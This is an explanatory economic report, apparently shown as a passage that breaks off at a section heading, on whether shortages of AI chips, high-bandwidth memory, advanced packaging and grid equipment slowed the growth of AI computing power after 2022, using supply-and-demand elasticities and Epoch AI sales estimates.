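# Do Price Spikes in Chips, Power and Grid Equipment Slow AI Deployment?

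## What has become scarce, and what would count as slowing AI?

Today's AI systems run on specialised processors, called AI chips, which their owners install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a big city. Their computing power, or "compute", is used to train AI models, run research experiments and answer users' requests. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies began to order more chips, memory and electrical equipment than manufacturers could deliver, and much of it rose steeply in price. Some kinds of computer memory rose in price by over 600 per cent in 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Spending kept growing despite the higher prices. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost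 $700 billion of capital spending (outlays on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) for 2026, most of it for AI.

Neither fact shows whether the shortages slowed AI. A high price stops only buyers who cannot or will not pay it, but a part that nobody can deliver stops every buyer. The answer also depends on what "AI" means, which could be anything from the world's stock of chips to the abilities of the best model.

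### From silicon to service

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, but nearly all of them rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to produce the chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes the finished chip as an assembly of several parts. TSMC cuts the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, from silicon wafers that it patterns with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, feeds data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins logic and memory in one package, a step called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin, densely wired silicon layer. Epoch AI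 estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so an order takes roughly four months even without a queue.

Supplies of logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging have all been tight since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. CNAS dates the packaging squeeze to 2023, whereas Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates it to late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch's quarterly data start only in 2024, so both can be right if packaging stayed tight throughout. HBM became the scarcest part during 2025. Advanced logic tightened last. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at around 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and at or near 100 per cent by the end of the year. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia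 and its rivals still faced shortages of both advanced logic and CoWoS packaging in July 2026.

Finished chips go into servers, and servers into racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so builders pipe liquid coolant to metal plates on the chips. Servers also need general-purpose processors (CPUs), which began to run short in 2026 because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, rely on them heavily. A very large site takes around two years to construct, and permission to build has often been scarce. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* cites a count showing that local opposition and lawsuits blocked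 or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025.

The building also needs electricity. Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply, and switchgear (breakers and switches) routes the current and cuts it off when something fails. A site that draws on the grid must first go through interconnection, which covers the study, approval and construction of the link. Some developers instead burn gas in turbines on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power, and most sites keep diesel generators for emergencies. *Key questions on energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and packaging as bottlenecks. CNAS judges that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and that chips took its place in 2026. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms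 at an industry forum in October 2026 still listed power as a hurdle for American data centres, along with construction speed, immature technology and funding, even as investment accelerated.

### Lead times and the scarcest input

Lead time is the time from placing an order to delivery. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, gives the IEA's lead times as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. A new chip factory takes two to four years, according to CNAS. With a five-year lead time, a developer who needs a new turbine for a building that takes two years to put up has to order it about three years before construction starts.

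Because a data centre needs every one of these things at once, a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Suppose each AI chip takes one logic die, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot, and that in a given month the factories can supply 100 dies, 640 stacks and 90 slots. The dies would allow 100 chips and the slots 90, but the memory allows only 80:

output = min(100, 640 ÷ 8, 90) = 80 chips.

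Memory is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits total output. Doubling the supply of dies would not produce any more chips. Increasing the memory supply by a fifth, to 768 stacks, would provide enough for 96 chips, but output would rise only to 90 because packaging would then be the limit. If the data centres waiting for those 90 chips had power for only 70, the other 20 would remain in storage.

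Buyers do not all face the same limit. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that theirs had moved from power to chips. CNAS also describes a feedback that the arithmetic leaves out. When companies expect to lack power, they order fewer chips, chipmakers respond to the weaker demand by building less capacity, and today's power shortage becomes a chip shortage in a few years.

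The input that limits production need not be expensive. In 2021 carmakers left cars worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. A carmaker could have paid many times the usual price for such a chip with little effect on the cost of the car, but chipmakers had already given the production slots to other customers. Parts of the AI supply chain now work the same way. Long contracts commit so much of the world's logic and memory production that, in CNAS's words, "additional capacity is unavailable at any price". TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs chips for Google.

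### How quantities respond to prices

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one per cent, over a stated period. OpenStax's *Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a landlord who lets 10,000 flats at $650 a month and 13,000 at $700. Relative to the average of the two points, quantity rises by 26.1 per cent and price by 7.4 per cent, so the elasticity is about 3.5. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. If it is 0.45, a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by 4.5 per cent. Economists call supply or demand "inelastic" when its elasticity is below one.

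How much supply responds to a higher price depends heavily on how long producers have to respond. If the price of ten-year-old whisky jumps today, distillers need at least ten years to put more of it on the market, as Macmillan's *The Elasticity of Supply* points out. The textbook also notes that an industry can expand more easily if it buys only a small share of the total supply of its inputs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phone chips, but HBM and CoWoS had so few other buyers that more output had to wait for new plants.

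### Why a price rise does not prove a slowdown

Let *s* be the supply elasticity and *d* the demand elasticity, and suppose that a surge of interest makes buyers want *g* per cent more at the old price. The price then rises by some percentage *p* until the two sides match. Sellers offer *s* × *p* per cent more than before and buyers take *g* − *d* × *p* per cent more, so for small changes

*p* = *g* ÷ (*s* + *d*), and the quantity sold rises by *s* × *g* ÷ (*s* + *d*).

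If *s* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3 and demand surges by 10 per cent, the price rises by 20 per cent and the quantity by 4 per cent. If demand stays the same but a supply shock, such as a fire, cuts the amount sellers offer at the old price by 10 per cent, the same elasticities again give a 20 per cent price rise, but the quantity falls by 6 per cent. The price alone therefore cannot show whether the market is growing or shrinking.

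Economists at the US central bank turned this into a test. In *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation*, Shapiro (2022) took monthly prices and quantities for 136 categories of consumer spending and predicted each month's values from the previous twelve months. Shapiro labelled a category demand-driven when price and quantity were both above or both below their predictions, and supply-driven when one was above and the other below. In the St. Louis Fed's *Supply, Demand and the Post-Lockdown Inflation Surge* (2025), Bill Dupor and Marie Hogan used an extension of this method and attributed two-thirds of the above-trend price growth of 2021 and 2022 to demand, though they attributed the growth in new and used car prices mostly to supply.

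For AI chips, the test has to use surprises rather than raw movements. Output has been more than doubling every year, so the raw test would indicate a demand shock almost regardless of what happened. If a fire cut one year's growth from 150 per cent to 100 per cent, price and quantity would still both rise. Even the refined test identifies only which kind of shock dominated, so a surge in demand can hide a smaller supply failure. This may have happened in memory, where makers cut their investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money, shortly before AI demand exceeded what they could supply. The test also gives no estimate of the elasticities.

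The rent on a given chip is a better sign of scarcity than the purchase price of the latest one, because chips improve. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The hourly rent on Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose by around 30 per cent between November 2025 and April 2026, according to The Economist, although one would expect it to fall as the chip aged.

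Prices can also understate a shortage. In *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (1958), Kenneth Arrow tried to explain why American employers complained for years that they could not find enough engineers while engineers' pay kept rising. He assumed that the price rises at a speed proportional to the shortage, meaning the gap between what buyers want and what sellers offer. In a single market, suppose demand at any given price grows by *e* units a year, each dollar added to the price closes the gap by *m* units, and the price rises by *k* dollars a year for each unit of shortage. The shortage *x* then changes at the rate *e* − *mkx*. It grows until it levels off at *e* ÷ (*mk*), while the price keeps rising by *e* ÷ *m* a year without reaching the level that would clear the market. The more slowly sellers adjust their prices (a small *k*), the larger the lasting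 shortage. TSMC looks like such a seller, since it reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when that means accepting lower prices. Arrow also assumed that demand grows by the same amount each year. AI demand has grown by a multiple each year, and in this model that would make the shortage keep growing too.

### What might slow, and compared with what

The shortages most directly affect total compute. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

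The largest training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips, because one developer can gather a bigger share of it. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with nine months for new compute sold worldwide. Single-site capacity is at best a rough proxy for the size of training runs, since the owner of a huge site may use it to serve customers.

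Customers' use of AI depends on how companies divide their compute and how much work they get out of it. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold. Companies can still ration compute while usage grows rapidly. In March 2026, Anthropic began limiting access to its models at busy times, and OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free compute for more profitable uses. Weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled over the first three months of that year.

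Model capability is the measure of AI progress least directly affected by shortages of grid equipment. It depends on compute and on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute, so if the number of chips doubles and better methods double what each chip achieves, effective compute quadruples. A chip shortage slows the growth of compute and may also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test new methods. The effect on capability also depends partly on how companies respond. CNAS lists the options for a company short of compute as tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a worse product. If a company turns customers away to protect its next training run, use of its models will slow but their capability may not.

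Each of these quantities can be compared with its earlier trend or with what buyers would have taken at the old price, and it can fall below one but not the other. In the numerical example, a surge in demand raised sales by 4 per cent, but buyers would have taken 10 per cent more at the old price. If sales had previously been growing by 3 per cent a year, their growth sped up, yet they still fell 6 percentage points short of what buyers wanted.

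The IEA's electricity figures show no slowdown when the baseline is an earlier forecast rather than the trend. Consumption by the world's data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025, in line with the agency's projection, and its central path to 2030, when consumption reaches about 950 terawatt-hours, stays close to the one it published in 2025. But the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also finds that bottlenecks have made the faster near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment, so growth is probably slower than that investment would otherwise have produced.

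Both comparisons have a weakness. A trend depends on its starting year, and a trend that includes the rush of 2023 will make almost any later year look slow. Nobody observes what buyers would have bought at the old price, and unfilled orders, the obvious substitute, overstate it. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers double-booked to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants and heavy losses. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced capacity was about three times what the company could produce. He has also admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the AI demand is real.

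## Has the growth of AI computing power slowed since 2022?

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate the growth of the world's compute from company accounts. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated quarterly sales by the largest chip designers. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from the end of that year, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024.

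### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of AI chips mainly by dividing revenue by price. It splits Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware between chip models using remarks from the company's earnings reports, then divides each part by an average price taken from press reports and analysts. For example, $10 billion of H100 revenue at $25,000 a chip means 400,000 chips. The estimate for Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which oversees their production. The Amazon estimate relies mainly on a company disclosure, and the Huawei estimate on outside analysts.

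The researchers then convert each chip model into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed with the H100's in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision type that AI developers now commonly use. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the resulting 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two. The Amazon figures are the weakest and the Nvidia figures the strongest, partly because the Nvidia figures can be checked against totals given by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. An error of the same percentage every quarter doesn't affect the growth rate, but an undercount of the newest chips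 does. Each Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the series may understate growth in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from Nvidia's revenue, so its count depends on the prices it assumes. It is least sure what buyers paid for an H100 in 2023, when the chip was in short supply, and uses a range of $27,000 to $35,000. The same revenue implies 30 per cent more chips at the bottom of that range than at the top. If Nvidia charged more than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate counts part of a price rise as extra chips.

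The database also counts deliveries, and a delivered chip may wait months for a building or power. In an analysis of who uses the world's compute, Epoch AI estimated that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were operating, assuming that chips start work one quarter after sale. With a two-quarter lag, the sales estimates would imply that a little under 13 million were operating. A worsening power shortage could therefore slow the growth of usable compute for some time before chip sales slowed.

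### Two growth rates and two starting dates

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The researchers fitted this trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter, so it measures growth in new compute, although their summary describes it as growth in total available capacity. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) estimate that the same quantity grew about 2.5-fold a year, but they measure only from 2024 onwards. For 2023 alone, Epoch AI estimates roughly six-fold growth.

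Most of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the starting date, not from a slowdown during 2026. In the quarterly table that Epoch AI published with the January estimate, Nvidia's sales hardly grew during 2022, from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. Nvidia and Google's combined total then rose 5.9-fold in a year, from about 91,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. A line fitted to the table's totals from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 rises about 2.7-fold a year. The slower pace was therefore already present in the January data, but the longer fit averaged it with the flat sales of 2022 and the rapid growth of 2023.

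That average also depends on which quarters are included. Fitting only the complete quarters, from spring 2022 to autumn 2025, gives growth of 3.9-fold a year. Adding the partial quarters at either end, the last of which covers less than a month of Nvidia's sales, lowers the rate to about 3.4-fold, so the published fit probably included them.

Juniewicz and You found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant, and they suggest that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia's third-quarter sales, added up from the January table, show how such a lull arises.

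| Third quarter of | Nvidia AI chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

In the year to autumn 2023 Nvidia sold 1.8 times as many chips as in the year before, and the average chip was 2.6 times as powerful because the H100 was replacing the older A100. Over the next year the number of chips rose 2.7-fold, but the average chip got slightly weaker because about a quarter of sales were H20s, a model that Nvidia had cut down to comply with American export rules on China. In the year after that, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips but 2.9 times as much compute, because most of the chips were Blackwells. Each Blackwell holds two logic dies, so the number of dies rose by about 80 per cent. Within a generation, Nvidia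 can increase the compute it sells only by shipping more chips, and the total jumps when a new generation arrives. As of the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

If the lull explains the slowdown, growth should pick up again as Rubin sales arrive. Google's TPU chips have already made a similar jump. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and that their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer models are also more powerful.

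### The largest data centres

Growth in computing power at the largest single sites has sped up. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, and about 760,000 by late May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI fits a seven-month doubling time to these records, equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. That dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though it is less likely to have missed record-breaking systems than ordinary ones.

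Power at the largest site has grown more slowly than compute, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Compute has grown faster because chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. A developer who cannot get a bigger power supply can still add compute by replacing old chips with new ones.

In the schedule Epoch AI published in June 2026, the record for the largest AI site does not rise for 15 months. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and in November it was still the largest site in the world. Several other sites should reach about 1 million by the end of 2026, but the next record, 2 million at a site called Goodnight that Google DeepMind will use, is not due until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion is then due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If every project keeps to its dates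 and no one announces a larger site that can open sooner, the record would grow about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, well below its recent pace.

### Capacity to run AI agents

Counting 8-bit operations suits some kinds of work better than others. An AI agent rereads a long record of its task at each step, and the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips often limits that work more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI therefore built an index of how fast different chips run models in practice. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li (2026) combined this index with the sales data to calculate that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. On average, each H100-equivalent could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

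The H100-equivalent series therefore understates how fast supply has grown for anyone selling AI services. Li's estimate covers only one year, so it cannot show whether growth in this kind of capacity is speeding up or slowing down. Capacity may also still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated the world's capacity to serve models in the spring of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, summarised their finding that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

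### Why growth fell from its 2023 pace

The simplest explanation is that 2023 was a one-off. Sales started from a very small base, ChatGPT persuaded many companies to buy at once, and Nvidia had a much better chip ready to ship. No industry can grow six-fold a year for long. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, which ended that January, to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Growth slowed from 3.4-fold to 2.6-fold, but the increase in dollars more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of compute in Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so 2.5-fold growth looks more like a return to the old pace than a fall below it.

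Supply limits could have produced the same numbers. Chip designers can take factory capacity from other products only once, and by 2025 there was little packaging or HBM capacity left to take. After that, sales could grow only as fast as new plants opened and designs improved. Both explanations can be true, with six-fold growth ending because it had started from a small base and scarce parts then holding growth to 2.5-fold instead of 3 or 4.

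Weaker demand is harder to reconcile with buyers' spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing four-fold a year and OpenAI's three-fold, both faster than the supply of new chips. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect guide to demand because it rises with prices as well as quantities. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also probably had less than a quarter of the world's working compute between them at the end of 2025. Cloud companies buy most of the rest, and in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money, so demand could weaken if lenders became less willing to fund them,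 even while customers wanted more compute.

Some observations would help to separate these explanations:

- **Rents on chips already in use.** Weak demand would push them down. They rose in early 2026, which fits a shortage.
- **Unsold stock.** If buyers were losing interest, finished chips would pile up at Nvidia and the server makers. Chips that pile up at the buyers' own sites point to missing power or buildings instead.
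- **What happens when new packaging and memory plants open.** If parts were the limit, chip sales should speed up soon afterwards. If growth stays near 2.5-fold while rents ease, the market has probably settled at the pace that buyers want.

The last of these is the best test and will take the longest, because a burst of Rubin sales could coincide with the new plants. Counting chips and H100-equivalents separately, as in the table above, would help separate their effects. On the evidence so far, most of the fall from six-fold growth came from the end of a one-off surge, and scarce parts probably kept growth since 2024 below what buyers would have paid for.

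### Turning a shortfall into a delay

A statement that the world has "2.3 times less compute than it would have had" is hard to picture. With steady growth it converts into time. If compute multiplies by *g* each year and stands at 1/*R* of the level on some faster path, it needs *t* more years to reach that level, where *g*^*t* = *R*. Taking logarithms,

delay in years = log *R* ÷ log *g*.

Suppose compute sales grow 2.5-fold a year for three years when they would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold. They end up 15.6 times as large as at the start instead of 35.9 times, so *R* is 2.3. The logarithm of 2.3 divided by the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.91, so sales run about 0.91 years, or 11 months, late. Dividing by the logarithm of 3.3 instead gives about 8 months, which is how long ago the faster path passed the slower path's current level.

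In this example, the delay grows by about 3.6 months for each year that growth stays slow. But if a single factory accident left sales 20 per cent below their path and growth then resumed at 2.5-fold a year, the delay would stay at about 3 months. The rule applies only to compute, and an 11-month delay in compute need not mean an equal delay in what AI models can do.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate used for comparison. The 3.3-fold rate includes the surge of 2023, which few people would have expected to repeat. Compared with the 2.7-fold pace of 2024 and most of 2025, three years at 2.5-fold growth would mean a delay of only 3 months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to support a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Three years at 2.5-fold growth would put the world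 about 4 months ahead of that forecast.

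## Which chip components ran short, and how quickly did supply respond?

Packaging ran short first, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then 3-nanometre logic. TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity every year, while memory makers raised output only slightly in a year when the price of ordinary memory rose about fivefold. If these shortages have held the growth of compute to 2.5-fold a year, growth should pick up once factories make more of the scarce parts.

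### Outbidding other buyers or waiting for a new plant

In Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, the four designers covered (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic. To double that supply, they would have needed about one in seven of the wafers that other customers were using. They already took over 90 per cent of packaging and of HBM, so taking everyone else's share would have raised their supply of either by at most 11 per cent.

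The same point holds for prices. Suppose AI designers buy a share *a* of a part, the industry's supply elasticity is *s*, and the demand elasticity of all other customers is *d*. When the price rises by 1 per cent, factories make *s* per cent more and the other customers buy *d* per cent less, and the AI designers can have both amounts. The supply elasticity that they face is therefore

(*s* + (1 − *a*) × *d*) ÷ *a*.

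If *s* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.5, the elasticity the designers face is 4.5 for logic, where their share is 12 per cent, and 0.17 for packaging, where it is 90 per cent. A 10 per cent higher price would bring them 45 per cent more logic but less than 2 per cent more packaging. The elasticity for logic would fall as their share grew, reaching 1 at 40 per cent.

The formula assumes that factories sell to the highest bidder, but TSMC often doesn't. A high share also doesn't prove that a part is scarce. The four American designers still took 80 to 85 per cent of packaging after the 2025 expansion, by which time Epoch AI judges the shortage had eased. Their share of HBM jumped in early 2025 partly because new American export controls shut out Chinese buyers, which left more HBM for everyone else. Samsung had shipped those buyers an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

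### Packaging capacity nearly doubled every year

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, so the figures below are analysts' estimates. Epoch AI uses the same figures for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 figure is from a Taiwanese newspaper report summarised in *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks chip and memory markets.

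| End of year | Wafers a month | Growth in the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9-fold |

Capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years. Outside packaging firms were expected to add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

TSMC had planned much of this growth before it knew how strong demand would be, so revisions to forecasts better show how it responded to unexpected demand. Around the start of 2025, Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* listed 2026 capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. In mid-2025 the trade publication DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage unlikely, because it expected export restrictions to cut sales of AI chips to China. The midpoint now expected is 30 per cent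 above the midpoint of Nenni's range and almost 50 per cent above the DIGITIMES forecast.

Packaging lines can expand this fast because they are simpler than chip factories. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. Customers also have some alternatives to TSMC. *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (TrendForce, 2026) describes orders spilling over to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and to a rival process from Intel.

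Even so, packaging stayed short. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Institutional investors put the gap between supply and demand at around 20 per cent in June and expected it to narrow to 10 per cent by the end of the year. By August, TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, said "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close" (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*).

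One reason is that packages keep growing. The largest that TSMC now makes in volume cover 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and TSMC plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028. Each of those will use about two and a half times as much wafer area as today's largest, so counting wafers overstates the growth in the number of packaged chips, though larger packages carry more computing power.

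Prices seem to have played a small part in the expansion of packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 per cent at the start of 2024 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. Spending on packaging therefore roughly doubled, and so did average capacity, so a large price rise is unlikely. Epoch AI's figures are modelled costs, not invoices, so they cannot rule out a modest rise. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that a larger one may be coming.

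### High-bandwidth memory and the wafers behind it

HBM supply tightened as packaging supply loosened. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200, so demand for HBM grew faster than demand for chips. HBM's share of component cost rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Epoch AI's ranges are 48 to 56 per cent and 60 to 67 per cent if only the cost of memory is uncertain. The ranges overlap if every component's cost is at an extreme. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending. Epoch AI attributes HBM's growing share to the larger amount of memory in each chip, so the growth is not evidence of a price spike.

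HBM prices rose far less than prices of ordinary memory, known as DRAM. Makers set HBM prices in annual contracts, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter. Evertiq (2026), an electronics trade site, reported that falling HBM contract prices held back SK Hynix's average price in the first quarter of 2026, when ordinary DRAM prices were forecast to almost double. The newsletter upcurious, in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, reports instead that Samsung and SK Hynix raised prices for the current generation of HBM by about 20 per cent for 2026, which is still far less than the increase for ordinary DRAM.

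This matters because HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same wafers. HBM dies are larger and more of them fail, so a wafer yields fewer gigabytes. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of the three big makers' wafers and of the total memory supplied:

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of memory supplied | Ordinary memory given up per gigabyte of HBM |
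|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 GB |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 GB |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 GB |

The last column is calculated from the other two. At the end of 2025, the 18 per cent of wafers used for HBM produced 8 per cent of the memory and the other 82 per cent produced 92 per cent, so an ordinary wafer yielded (92 ÷ 82) ÷ (8 ÷ 18) = 2.5 times as much memory as an HBM wafer. Upcurious gives a ratio of about 3, rising towards 4 with HBM4, the newest generation.

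A memory maker gains from switching a wafer to HBM only if a gigabyte of HBM earns roughly three times as much as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so when the ordinary price rises fivefold, the HBM price needed to justify the switch does too. TrendForce calculates that a wafer of ordinary server memory has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. By August, HBM's profit margin trailed that of ordinary memory by about 40 percentage points, according to reports gathered in TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). Analysts cited there expected HBM prices to rise by more than 50 per cent in 2027, and the bank UBS expected 79 per cent.

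EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $6,900 to $12,700 for the 288 gigabytes in one chip. The brokerage Fubon Research estimates that Nvidia could pay nearly double for HBM and still keep a gross margin of 75 to 80 per cent by raising its own prices. A buyer that can pass on its costs this way cuts its orders very little when the price rises.

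Nvidia can respond to a memory shortage by putting less memory in each chip. It is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with HBM stacks of 8 dies instead of 12, because it expects DRAM to stay scarce through 2027 and is unsure how soon the 12-die stacks will be ready. That would let the same number of dies supply more chips.

HBM is made from the same DRAM wafers as phone and PC memory. AI designers take more than 90 per cent of finished HBM but well under a third of all DRAM wafers, so in principle they can outbid phone and PC makers for more. Their rising share of wafers suggests that they are doing so, but annual contracts and the need for separate plants to stack the dies slow the shift. Each supplier must also win approval for each generation of chip. Nvidia approved three suppliers of HBM4 in June 2026, and early estimates gave SK Hynix 60 to 70 per cent of the orders for Rubin.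 Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* argues that this approval, more than production capacity, is now the bottleneck. Approval explains well which memory maker gets the orders, but it explains the total shortage less well, since approving a third supplier should add to supply, and all three makers were already short of wafers.

### Ordinary memory: five times the price for slightly more output

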